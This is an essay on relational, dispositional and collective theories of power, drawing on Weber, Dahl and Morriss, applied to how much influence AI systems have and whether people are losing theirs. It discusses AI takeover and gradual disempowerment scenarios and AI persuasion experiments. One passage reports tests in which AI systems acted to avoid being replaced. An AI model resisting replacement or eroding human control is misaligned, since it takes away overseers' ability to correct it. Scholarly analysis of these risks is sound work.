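# What counts as power when judging the influence of AI: relational, dispositional and collective conceptions

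## The question and three test cases

Social and political theorists disagree about what power is. Some define it as a relation in which one actor changes what another does. Others define it as a capacity that an actor has even when not using it, or as something that people have only while they act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes these disagreements as "seemingly intractable". It also reports one explanation for them, that scholars shape the concept to suit the questions they bring to it, so a definition that suits a theorist of democracy may not suit a theorist of social movements.

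The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because two claims about power recur in the debate over its effects. One is that AI is gaining power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power in the age of AI, places AI beside the state, enterprises and the people as a centre of power, and finds its power most obvious at present in knowledge and public narrative. The other is that people are losing power. Each claim can be true on one meaning of "power" and false on another, and neither follows from the other without further argument, though they are easily mistaken for a single claim that power has passed from people to AI.

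An AI system that becomes able to predict the shapes of proteins has gained power if power is the capacity to bring about results. If power is control over people, the system has so far gained none, because the new skill does not enable it to make anybody do anything.

The claim about people divides in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a clinical study which found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. These clinicians could do less on their own than before. They may have been able to do more with the system switched on, but the figure does not show this. It also does not show whether anyone had gained control over them, as a hospital would if it began to require its clinicians to follow the system's findings.

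Two terms distinguish such meanings. Power-over is a relation in which one actor can change what another does or how the other fares. Power-to is an actor's capacity to bring something about, whether or not this affects anyone else. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) illustrates power-over with Alice, who wants Bob to hand over his firm's secrets. She can harm him directly by breaking his arm. She can change his options by threatening to break his arm unless he talks, or by hacking his computer so that she gets his emails whatever he decides. She can also try to change his beliefs and desires, for instance by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society. Power-over therefore need not involve force, and Lazar does not treat it as bad in itself. His example of power-to is the greater power of wealthy voters to influence political outcomes.

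### Three conceptions of power

The relational conception holds that power exists between actors and can be seen in the effect one has on another. The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor within a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. The American political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

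On the dispositional conception, power is a capacity that exists even when nobody uses it, just as an unstruck match can still be lit. The political theorist Peter Morriss defends this view. Steven Lukes, who had earlier argued against defining power as power-to, later called power "a potentiality, not an actuality", and added that it may never become actual.

The collective conception comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who understood power as the human ability "to act in concert", that is, together and with one another's support. Such power belongs to a group, arising when people act together and vanishing when they disperse.

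Neither power-over nor power-to belongs to only one of the three conceptions. The dispositional view allows for both. On that view, a judge who can jail a witness has power over the witness even when the judge jails nobody. A group that acts together also has a power to do things, though no member has that power alone.

### What people lose when they lose power

In its plainest sense, disempowerment is a loss of power by people, so the word is as ambiguous as "power" itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper about a person who receives advice from an AI system, therefore defines power before it states any theorem about losing it. One of its conditions is that a measure of power must track a person's ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes already are. Much of the wider debate does not settle what power means, so two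 writers who both warn of disempowerment may mean different losses.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: subjection to illegitimate power-over, loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, and humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He notes that much of the discussion of AI takeover centres on the third. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but no longer have any meaningful say in where civilisation is going. The paper counts this as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost, for good, every realistic means of regaining that influence. Formal authority could survive both losses, since a parliament might go on debating and voting long after its votes had stopped deciding anything important.

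The paper represents effective human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). It treats the probability that the loss is permanent separately, so a society could score low for a time and still have good prospects of recovery. The scale is a shorthand, not a measurement, because someone has to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, as the paper acknowledges. A single number also does not show how influence is distributed among people. A high score might describe a working democracy or a world in which a few owners of AI systems decide everything, and most people in the second world would have reason to call themselves disempowered.

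Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use the word rather differently in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions do not fit their own values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest asks an assistant to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates the person's position. The person could still submit an accurate comment, but Sharma and colleagues state explicitly that their concept concerns outcomes and not capacities. They found a severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They could mostly measure only the potential, because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or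 do. The finding is evidence about how people fare in particular exchanges with an assistant, but it cannot show that users had become less able to act or that anyone had gained power over them.

### Sudden seizure and slow loss

Writers on AI risk also disagree about how people would lose their influence. The older and more familiar picture is a takeover, in which AI systems seize power and so disempower humanity, in most versions over a short period. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces human labour and thought in each. This kind of loss doesn't require any system to seize power, and it may not happen on any particular day.

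Speed and agency usually go together in these accounts, but they are separate matters. Bales mentions a group of people who use AI systems to seize power. That could happen as fast as any takeover by machines, but the group would hold the power and everyone else would lose it. He also mentions a world that becomes so complex, through growing use of AI, that people struggle to understand it or shape what happens, though nobody need have taken control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) states that people can lose control even where no AI system gains it, so it focuses more on what people can no longer do than on what AI systems can do.

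Gradual scenarios can also end differently. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" with an "accumulative" hypothesis. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, groups this work with that of Kulveit and colleagues. Both scenarios begin slowly, but people lose different things in them. People whose civilisation has collapsed have lost the capacity to do most things, while people who are rich and safe but have no say in public affairs have lost something much more specific. The two losses look alike only on some conceptions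 of power.

Policy documents tend to group all these routes under "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers AI systems that undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals, people who deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and gradual changes through which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. On active undermining, it adopts the judgement of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control, but it notes tests in which systems used limited capabilities of this sort, for example to avoid being replaced. That judgement is about what systems can do against people who want to keep control, so it has little bearing on a loss that happens because people hand over one task after another.

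### The cases

Three imagined cases keep the facts fixed while the meaning of power varies. They assume only that we can describe an AI system as having capacities and effects. For example, it can open a switch, which makes the lights go out. The system need not be conscious or have wishes of its own. Some deny that such a system can hold social power in its own right, and *Agents Without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, lends support to that doubt by contesting the idea that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, the power may belong to the system's owner. On Lazar's account, it belongs to whoever keeps effective control of the system, and the system is a tool.

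**The grid case.** An AI system runs a city's electricity network. The utility company that owns it has given it the general task of keeping the supply steady and does not direct its individual commands. The system can cut off any district within seconds without anyone's approval, and neither the company's staff nor the residents could block the command before it took effect. It has never cut off a district or threatened to. Every home and business gets the electricity it needs at the ordinary price. The residents live exactly as they would if the system could not cut them off. Nobody has bought a generator, moved house or kept quiet at a public meeting for fear of being cut off.

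**The budget case.** An AI system decides each year how a city spends its public money, and officials pay out the money as it directs. The residents happen to agree about what they want, which this year is more frequent buses and school repairs. The budget provides both, and earlier budgets also provided what the residents wanted at the time. The residents are free to vote, petition and demonstrate, but none of this affects the system's decisions, which are based on its own data on costs, traffic and public health. If they had wanted a stadium instead, they would still have got the buses and school repairs. They also cannot replace the system, change its instructions or reverse its decisions.

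**The strike case.** Several hundred people handle claims for an insurance company. Their union could once win better pay by threatening to strike, because a stoppage would have left customers waiting for their money and driven many of them to competitors. Then a software firm releases an AI system that can do all of the handlers' work at no greater cost, and that any insurer could put into service within a day. The firm built it for the whole industry and has never heard of this union. The insurance company has not bought the system, dismissed anyone, mentioned AI in negotiations or tried to weaken the union, and nobody has threatened the handlers. Their legal right to strike, their pay and their hours have not changed. The union has the same members, who are as ready as ever to stop work together. But a strike that would once have halted the company's business would now interrupt it for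 a day at most, and the company no longer offers anything in response to the threat of one.

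## Weber and Dahl: power as an effect on other people

Weber wrote little about power itself beyond a one-sentence definition and some fragments, yet Anter, in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber*, calls that definition the most widely used concept of power in the world. Weber defines power as the chance a person has, within a social relationship, of carrying out his own will even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on. Parts of this definition are hard to apply when the supposed holder of power is a machine.

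Anter suggests "probability" as the best paraphrase of Weber's word *Chance*. On that reading, power is a matter of degree. Weber remarked in another context that such a chance can be very great or infinitely small. A lobbyist who gets her way with a reluctant minister once in twenty attempts has a little power over him, and there is no threshold at which power begins.

Weber defines power as the chance of carrying out one's own will, so it involves intention. Someone whose careless remark sends a crowd running has affected the crowd without having power over it in this sense. An AI system with no wishes of its own would also lack such power, and any power exercised through it would be its owner's. One could extend "will" to cover whatever goal a system pursues, but Weber's definition leaves open whether to do so.

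For Weber, power could overcome resistance, but nobody has to resist for it to exist. The German text, reproduced in Gabriel's *Macht* (2018), has *auch gegen Widerstreben*, "even against resistance". The older English translation of Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) has "despite resistance", which might suggest that somebody must actually resist. On Anter's reading, people may hate the person who has power over them, or even rebel, and the relationship continues until that person has no chance of prevailing. Anter contrasts power with what Weber called rulership, the chance that particular people will obey a particular kind of command. Unlike power, rulership depends on the consent of the ruled.

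For Weber, the chance to impose one's will may rest on anything, from charisma or rational argument to bribery. He concluded that power was "sociologically amorphous" and focused on rulership instead.

Weber's definition also doesn't help distinguish power from agreement when there is no resistance to observe. Suppose the minister was never reluctant and does what the lobbyist asks every time. She may have great power over him, or he may agree with her, and the record of requests and results would look the same. Dahl solved this problem by comparing what people do with what they would have done otherwise.

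### Dahl's measure

Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would think he had made them. He then imagines a policeman at an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead. The policeman orders the drivers to turn, and they turn. The drivers comply in both cases, but only the policeman has power over them, because without his order they would have gone straight on.

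Dahl thought it uninformative to say only that A has power over B. A fuller statement gives the base, means, scope and amount of the power. The base consists of the resources A can draw on, which for an American president dealing with a senator include jobs to hand out, the veto, popularity with voters and personal charm. The base is passive until A uses it, and the means are A's ways of using it, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is what B does in response, such as voting for a bill. The amount is a probability, which is meaningful only for a given means and scope. A president might be very likely to win a senator's vote on a treaty by promising a judgeship, but have almost no chance of winning one on taxes by charm.

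Dahl then sets conditions for a power relation. A's action must come before B's response, if only by a moment. He describes a corporation whose top officials immediately carry out every policy the president announces, until an investigation finds that the head of the sales department had already proposed each policy to the president. A and B must also have some connection through which influence could pass. Dahl leaves "connection" undefined but values the condition because it lets a researcher rule out many supposed power relations early.

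A's action must also make a difference, and Dahl expresses this as a subtraction. Let p1 be the probability that B does x if A acts, and p2 the probability that B does x if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, for that act and that response, is

M = p1 − p2.

The letter M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1 in 100, then M = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, and Dahl has no power over Jones's reading by that means. If he threatens to fail Jones in the course unless he reads it, and the chance rises to 99 in 100, then M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which is nearly complete power. Dahl's power over Jones therefore depends on the means he uses. The same calculation applies to a union's threat to strike.

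M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does x if A acts and never does it otherwise. Its minimum is −1, and Dahl calls values below zero negative power. A father has negative power over his son if the boy reliably goes swimming when asked to stay in and mow the lawn, but would have stayed at home if he hadn't been asked. When M is zero, B's behaviour is statistically independent of A's act and there is no power relation.

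Dahl departs from Weber by stating that M does not depend on A's intent. If a chatbot mentions a brand of running shoe in passing and some users buy it who otherwise would not have, M is positive even though nobody was trying to sell shoes. M is much easier to apply to AI than Weber's definition because nobody has to decide whether a machine has a will. But M also counts effects that most people would hesitate to call power, such as the effect of the careless remark on the crowd.

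Dahl excludes machines for practical reasons. He limits power relations to human beings, including groups, offices and governments. Everyday speech also includes animals and objects in such relations, but he thought people alone gave a theorist enough to study, and that the social theory he was building on was interesting only when it dealt with people. Applying M to AI systems therefore goes beyond what Dahl meant to cover, though the calculation is the same when A is software.

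### Senators, chameleons and AI assistants

Dahl and his colleagues March and Nasatir tried to apply the idea to the United States Senate. They ranked the 34 senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 by their influence on the Senate's votes, separately for foreign policy and for tax and economic policy. Ideally they would have known whether, before each vote, a senator had worked for the bill, worked against it or done nothing. No such record existed, and they could hardly have reconstructed one for eight years of business, so they took each senator's own vote as a sign of what he had done beforehand.

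M seems to require a comparison with what happens when a senator does nothing, but a vote cannot show that he did nothing. Dahl avoids this problem by adding a senator's power in favour of a bill to his power against it. Let f be the probability that the Senate passes a bill when a senator works for it, n the probability when he does nothing, and a the probability when he works against it. His power in favour is f − n and his power against is n − a, so the sum is f − a, which does not include n. The study compared senators in pairs, ranking one above another if the Senate was more likely to pass bills that he favoured and the other opposed than bills on which their positions were reversed. Senator George, whom nearly every seasoned observer considered the most powerful man in the Senate on these subjects, ranked in the top group on both.

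But a senator might influence nobody, guess how the majority will vote and vote the same way. If he always guesses correctly, Dahl's method gives him the highest rank, even though, as Dahl points out, the Senate has power over him. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. In a variant, a senator always follows a powerful colleague. Senator Hoey also ranked in the top group on both subjects. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey simply followed George, but if Hoey had done so every time, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anybody.

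The formula is sound here, because a chameleon makes no difference to the result and so his true M is zero. The problem is in the data, which show who was on the winning side but not what would have happened without the chameleon.

Many AI assistants may be in the chameleon's position. Suppose an assistant suggests a film each evening, and a user takes the suggestion 95 times out of 100. If the assistant has learned her habits so well that she would have picked the same film 94 times out of 100 anyway, M is only 0.01, though its maker might cite the 95 as proof of influence and a critic might cite it as proof of control. Most of the influence runs from her past choices to the assistant's suggestions. This is harder to detect than in the senator's case, because the assistant's suggestion comes before her choice and so meets Dahl's condition about timing. To measure the assistant's effect,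 someone would have to withhold its suggestions on randomly chosen evenings and see what she picks.

### A persuasion trial as an estimate of M

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of roughly this kind on AI persuasion, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

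The control group estimates Dahl's p2, because it shows what people would have said without the persuasion. Random assignment deals with his chameleon problem, because people who were going to change their minds anyway should be about equally common in every group. Over the first two experiments, AI moved attitudes an average of 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. Elite competitive debaters, who had practised for the task and could win cash bonuses, moved them 6.0 points less than AI did. In the third experiment, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved attitudes 6.9 points further than the control did, but 5.9 points less than AI.

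These figures are averages on a scale of agreement, whereas M is a difference between probabilities of doing something. The fourth experiment comes closer to measuring M. Participants talked with an AI model (Claude Opus 4.6), a canvasser from the same firm or a control, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, so the AI's M for giving something was about 0.06 greater. This follows because p2, the probability of giving without any appeal, is the same for both persuaders and cancels when we subtract one M from the other.

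Dahl's distinction between base and means also helps in interpreting the results. He noted that comparing different bases or means requires holding one or both constant. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they slowed the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of about 50 words and a delay of about a minute and a half before each. The AI then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and persuaded people about as well as debaters who had received coaching. Much of its advantage therefore seems to have come from how much information it could supply in the time available. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and M does not measure the difference between informing someone and misleading her.

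M also has no term for how long an effect lasts. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the effect of AI on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, made about four and a half months later. In Dahl's terms, what someone says right after a conversation and what she believes months later are different scopes, and the AI had much more power over the first.

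Even the immediate figures may not carry over to ordinary life. The participants had chosen to take paid online surveys, and in the policy experiments they typed to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, which is more attention than most persuaders get. Still, a trial with a control group is much better evidence of power than a contest. In *This House Debates AI*, independent raters judged that Llama 3.1, an older model, won 51.2% of its 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. This win rate reflects who the raters thought argued better, but it gives no estimate of M because it does not measure what anyone would have believed without the debate.

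### Whether the power is the AI system's own

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how the AI's messages affected people, which doesn't settle whether the power belonged to the AI or to the researchers, who had instructed the models what to argue for and which strategy to use. On Lazar's test, an AI system very likely has power over a person if it can substantially affect her, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A program that only applies fixed rules may be a mere tool, in which case the people who put it in place have the power. A system may have power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale beyond its makers' effective control. Lazar adds that it need not be conscious or a moral agent to have power.

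In the trial, the condition about control is the doubtful one, because the researchers had set the goal. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that influence could go to whoever can best deploy persuasive AI, or to the companies that build it, because these companies can decide which positions their models argue for.

Lazar nevertheless regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. Whether he is right depends on what effective control requires. If it requires choosing or checking each answer, no company controls a chatbot that talks to millions of people. If it only requires being able to retrain or withdraw the chatbot when the company dislikes its answers, the company has control and the power belongs to the company. The second reading fits better with Lazar's own remark that developers who make a model refuse certain requests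 are also using it to govern users.

Lazar measures A's power over B by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and how robust A's effects on B are, from deciding whether B lives to deciding which advertisements she sees. Scope is how much of B's life and how many of her choices A can affect. Dahl uses "scope" more narrowly, for the particular responses in question. Concentration is how many people A has power over. Lazar departs most from Dahl on degree, because Dahl's M, the change A makes in the probability of B's response, doesn't reflect the stakes. It can be 0.3 whether B is choosing a soap or giving up a kidney. Probability still matters to Lazar. If software disables a leased car as soon as the driver misses a payment, the bank has more power over her than when it had to rely on debt collectors, because the penalty is more certain.

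Very small effects can also add up. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which A can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent. A's power over any single voter is negligible, but A may well decide the election.

Neither Weber nor Dahl has a formula for combining such dimensions, and Dahl argued that none could be valid in general. In his example, he could almost certainly get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought it impossible to say who had more power without treating the two groups and the two kinds of response as comparable. A claim that one AI system is more powerful than another, or than a government, has the same difficulty until it specifies the people and the kinds of response involved.

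### The grid case

The system that runs the city's electricity could cut off any district but never has. Dahl defines power by what A *can* get B to do, and on that wording the system may well have power over the residents. His measure is harder to apply. Suppose the act is cutting off a district and the response is that its residents spend the night elsewhere. We can estimate p2, the probability of that response without the act, from any ordinary evening. We have no observations for estimating p1, the probability with the act, because the system has never cut off a district. M, the difference between the two, is therefore unknown. Setting it at zero would assume that residents behave the same with or without a blackout, which nobody has checked and few would believe.

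Dahl ends his paper with a dialogue in which a researcher who trusts only measurable concepts complains that the necessary data may not exist. A theorist replies that the definition requires only observations we can imagine making, and that it is still useful as a standard for judging cruder measures. For the grid, a researcher could estimate p1 from blackouts in other cities. That estimate might be good, but a researcher who used only the system's own record would have nothing to report. Concluding from this that the system has no power would be what Morriss calls the exercise fallacy, the mistake of equating having power with using it.

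Weber's definition fits the case in one respect, because nobody could block the command and the system would almost certainly prevail against resistance. It fits badly in others, because the system has shown no will to cut anyone off and may not even have a social relationship with the residents. In a passage reproduced on Lernhelfer, a German study site, Weber counts omissions as social action but excludes conduct that takes account only of how objects will behave. A system that responds only to voltage and load would therefore seem not to be engaged in social action.

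Other ways of measuring an effect on people do not depend on a record of past acts. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared Dahl's formula with four alternatives. One of them, by the sociologist Georg Karlsson, defines i's power over j as the gap between the best and worst outcomes i can bring about for j. In the grid case, this is the gap between a lit, heated home and a dark, cold one, which is already large on the system's first day. Riker held that power in Karlsson's sense does not exist where nobody manipulates or wants to. But the formula refers only to the acts open to i, so by that measure the system seems to have considerable power whatever it has done.

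Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed another rival measure, for voting bodies. They imagine the members joining one side one at a time, in every possible order, and count how often each member's vote gives that side enough votes to win. If three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a simple majority is needed, the largest member casts the deciding vote in two thirds of the orders. Each of the others does so in one sixth, even though one has 49 times as many votes as the other. The calculation needs only the voting rules, so it can be done before anyone has voted.

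Riker illustrates the difference between the two approaches with three people who have equal chances of influencing an outcome and no chance of influencing one another. Shapley and Shubik would give each of them a third of the power, while Dahl's M is zero for every pair. Riker explains that Dahl measures power over people, which can be zero for everyone, while Shapley and Shubik measure power over outcomes, which somebody always has as long as there are outcomes. He traces this to different ideas of cause. Dahl's approach treats a cause as a recipe for making something happen, and Shapley and Shubik's treats it as a full account of the conditions under which it happens. Riker preferred the second idea, but conceded that the Shapley-Shubik index was too limited to committees to serve as a general definition. If we still treat the grid as a committee with one voting member, the system has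 all the power over where the current goes, and the residents have none, even when the whole city is supplied.

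## Morriss: power as a capacity that need not be used

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, second edition 2002), Peter Morriss argued that power is a dispositional concept, like solubility. He thought political scientists had mistakenly looked for an event, something A does to B that an observer could record. Morriss and Pansardi's handbook chapter *POWER* (2024) still discusses power as a dispositional concept.

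A lump of sugar that stays in a dry bowl is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water. A piece of chalk in the same bowl may behave identically for years, but it is not soluble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object never has to behave in any particular way to have its dispositions. In the same sense, a new constitutional court has the power to strike down laws on its first morning, even if nobody has brought a case yet.

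### Two fallacies

A football referee who sends nobody off all season was still able to send players off in every match. Measuring his power by counting red cards would wrongly suggest that he had none. This is the exercise fallacy, which equates power with its use. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, connects it with an older complaint by the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz that Dahl's definition lets us identify power only where somebody visibly exercises it. The complaint fits Dahl's methods better than his definition, which refers to what someone can do, although researchers gathering evidence tend to record only what someone did.

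Avoiding the fallacy does not mean assuming that unused power is everywhere. The spectators haven't sent anyone off either, and they couldn't have.

The vehicle fallacy is the mistake of equating power with the resources that give rise to it. Morriss's example is whisky, which has the power to intoxicate because it contains alcohol. The alcohol is the vehicle of that power, not the power itself. People knew that whisky made them drunk long before chemists could explain why, and an amount that sends one drinker to sleep may hardly affect another. Money, votes and weapons are vehicles in the same sense. A billionaire adrift in a lifeboat still has his fortune but can't buy water with it. Judging how powerful a company's AI is by counting the company's chips risks the same mistake.

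### Ability and ableness

Whether the billionaire has lost his power or only the chance to use it depends on which of Morriss's two senses of power we mean. Ability is what a person could do in suitable conditions, and ableness is what she can do in the conditions she is actually in. A surgeon on a train without instruments has the ability to remove an appendix but not the ableness.

Having the ableness to do something without the ability is rarer. A man who can't swim can still cross a stretch of the Dead Sea on his back, because the salt keeps him afloat. He has the ableness to cross that water but not the ability to cross water in general. The example works only if "suitable" conditions are fairly ordinary ones. If any conditions counted, however favourable, he would have the ability too, and so would nearly everyone.

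Philosophers of action make a similar distinction between general and specific abilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, and nothing prevents her from serving. She has the specific ability to serve. An equally good player with no racquet, miles from any court, has only the general ability. Some general abilities can also be exercised in a wider range of circumstances than others. One player may be able to serve in almost any weather, and another only in still air on a well-kept court. Similarly, two politicians may both be able to get bills through parliament, but one may need a large majority and a quiet press to do it.

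*Abilities* distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability, which involves control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll a six, in a thin sense, because she did it, but she lacked the intentional ability because she could not do it at will. Most talk of power seems to require intentional ability, and *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* includes control in its definition, on which agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.

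Morriss distinguished practical, moral and evaluative purposes for asking about power, and whether ability or ableness matters more depends on the purpose. A hospital filling tonight's rota needs to know which surgeons can operate tonight, while a medical school awarding degrees cares about ability. Ableness can also be scarce when ability is common. A thousand people may know how to play tennis, but a single court has room for only four of them at a time.

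Morriss did not always use his term "ableness" strictly. *The Uses of 'Power'* (1988), a review of the first edition of his book, points out that an index he called a measure of ableness also counts success that falls outside ableness. The reviewer would reserve the word for what Morriss calls active power.

### When a disposition and its "if" statement come apart

These definitions all explain power with closely related words, such as "can", "able" and "capacity". Parietti objects that they are circular because "can" just means "has the power to", and that replacing "can" with "ability" or "ableness" does not help. He credits Morriss with bringing the debate back to the concept of power itself, but thinks Morriss's account is still circular.

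An "if" statement seems to offer a way to define power without using a word for power. On the simplest analysis of dispositions, an object is disposed to do something in a certain condition if and only if it would do it if that condition occurred. On the matching analysis of ability, a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) recounts how the philosophers Moore and Ayer hoped that an analysis of this kind would reconcile free will with determinism.

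But philosophers have found cases in which an object has a disposition even though the matching "if" statement is false. A fragile glass in thick packing wouldn't break if someone struck it, because the packing would absorb the blow. Many would say that the glass is still fragile, which is why somebody packed it. The packing keeps the disposition from showing but doesn't remove it.

C. B. Martin describes a stranger case, in which the disposition itself disappears. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but a device on this wire detects any approaching conductor and makes the wire dead before contact. The wire is live now, yet it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. The device could also work in reverse, making a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. It would then be true that the wire would conduct if touched, even though the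 dead wire lacks the disposition.

Both problems also arise for power. A general who has the authority to order an attack, but whose signals officer has resolved not to pass the order on, is like the packed glass. A bank clerk has the authority to make payments of any size, but the bank's software withdraws that authority as soon as she types in more than £10,000. Like the wire's current, her authority disappears just when she would use it. She arguably never had the power to make a large payment, though few people would say that the wire was never live.

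David Lewis tried to save the "if" analysis by looking at intrinsic properties, those a thing has regardless of its surroundings. The live wire has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them for long enough while a conductor touched it, so Lewis's analysis correctly counts it as live. The analysis still fails for the glass, which keeps its structure throughout but does not break. It also fits the clerk badly, because her authority consists of entries in the bank's records and other people's willingness to act on them, and neither is intrinsic to her.

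Another defence, by the philosophers Choi and Gundersen, seems to deserve more attention from theorists of power. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but is not disposed to break when struck. This is much like the distinction between a person's ability, which concerns what they can do in other conditions, and their ableness, which concerns what they can do in conditions as they are. The general then has the ability to launch an attack but lacks the ableness, and nobody has to decide which is his real power.

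The political scientist Keith Dowding disagrees with Morriss on much else, but he also thinks that a disposition must be specified together with its conditions. In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding (2008) remarks that we call ordinary objects fragile at the temperatures we handle them at, whereas a scientist would define fragility relative to temperature. If a divine agent sometimes interfered, he says, we could look for the conditions in which it did so, perhaps always on wet Tuesdays, or treat its interference as random. Dahl thought a statement about power was incomplete unless it specified the power's means and scope. A dispositional account requires the conditions as well, and in politics the list of things that might get in the way has no obvious end.

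The word "tried" also raises a problem, because a man with a paralysing fear of heights might climb the ladder if he tried, but be unable to try. Some newer theories treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that these theories share some of the older analysis's problems.

### Dowding's objections

Dowding agrees with Morriss that power is a disposition, but disagrees about what that disposition depends on and how to measure it. Lukes and Haglund (2005) report in *Power and Luck* that he defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from this one only in what other people want. A committee member's power therefore stays the same when her colleagues change their minds, although her chance of winning today's vote may rise or fall.

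Dowding's earliest objection concerned ableness. Suppose that two members of a committee of five favour a proposal and two oppose it, so the fifth decides. The political theorist Brian Barry argued that she has power as ableness but not as ability, because she can settle the matter as things stand, but only because of how her colleagues are divided. Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, replied that she has neither, because her position is due to the chance arrangement of everyone's preferences. Each member has a resource, which she can use powerfully in certain conditions if she realises that they hold. If nobody has told the fifth member how the others will vote, she may stay at home and never learn that she could have decided the matter. Dowding concluded that Morriss's distinction broke down logically, though he thought a similar distinction mattered for judging power and liberty.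 By 2008 he was calling Morriss's distinction important.

#### Whether the vehicle fallacy is a fallacy

Dowding also argues that equating power with resources is not a fallacy if we measure the resources relationally, because the power of money depends on how much other people have. A bidder with £500,000 will get the house if her rivals have £400,000 each, but will lose it to someone with £600,000.

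This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that resources are useless as a guide, but it is less clear that it removes the fallacy. In the voting body described earlier, the member with 49 votes was no more likely to cast the deciding vote than the member with one. Comparing their votes is misleading unless we also know how many it takes to win. Dowding can answer that the rules belong among the resources, and in a note he suggests identifying resources with the rules of the game. But if "resources" includes what everyone else has and the rules they all act under, it includes most of what the capacity depends on. Morriss could accept nearly all of this and still distinguish the bidder's money from what she can do with it.

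Dowding concludes that strategy is part of the concept of power, because what people can achieve with a resource depends on how others use theirs. In a chapter of *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (Braham 2004), Braham and Manfred Holler take nearly the opposite view. They follow Morriss in calling power a generic ability to effect outcomes, and argue that a measure of someone's power should ignore that person's preferences.

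Their argument is easiest to follow in an example they take from Napel and Widgrén, who wanted to build strategy into such measures. A federal government needs the approval of only one of two provinces to pass a law, and the provinces can't pass it without the government. The government makes one province a take-it-or-leave-it offer of almost nothing in return for its support. The province accepts because it would get nothing if it refused. Napel and Widgrén infer that the provinces have almost no power.

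The Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, gives a different result. A member's score is the share of the coalitions it could belong to in which its departure would turn a win into a defeat. Each province could belong to four coalitions: itself alone, itself with the other province, itself with the federal government, and all three together. Its departure would cause a defeat only in the third, so its score is 1/4. The federal government scores 3/4. Braham and Holler defend such scores by arguing that power is a potential, and that a province which would never rationally walk out can still do so.

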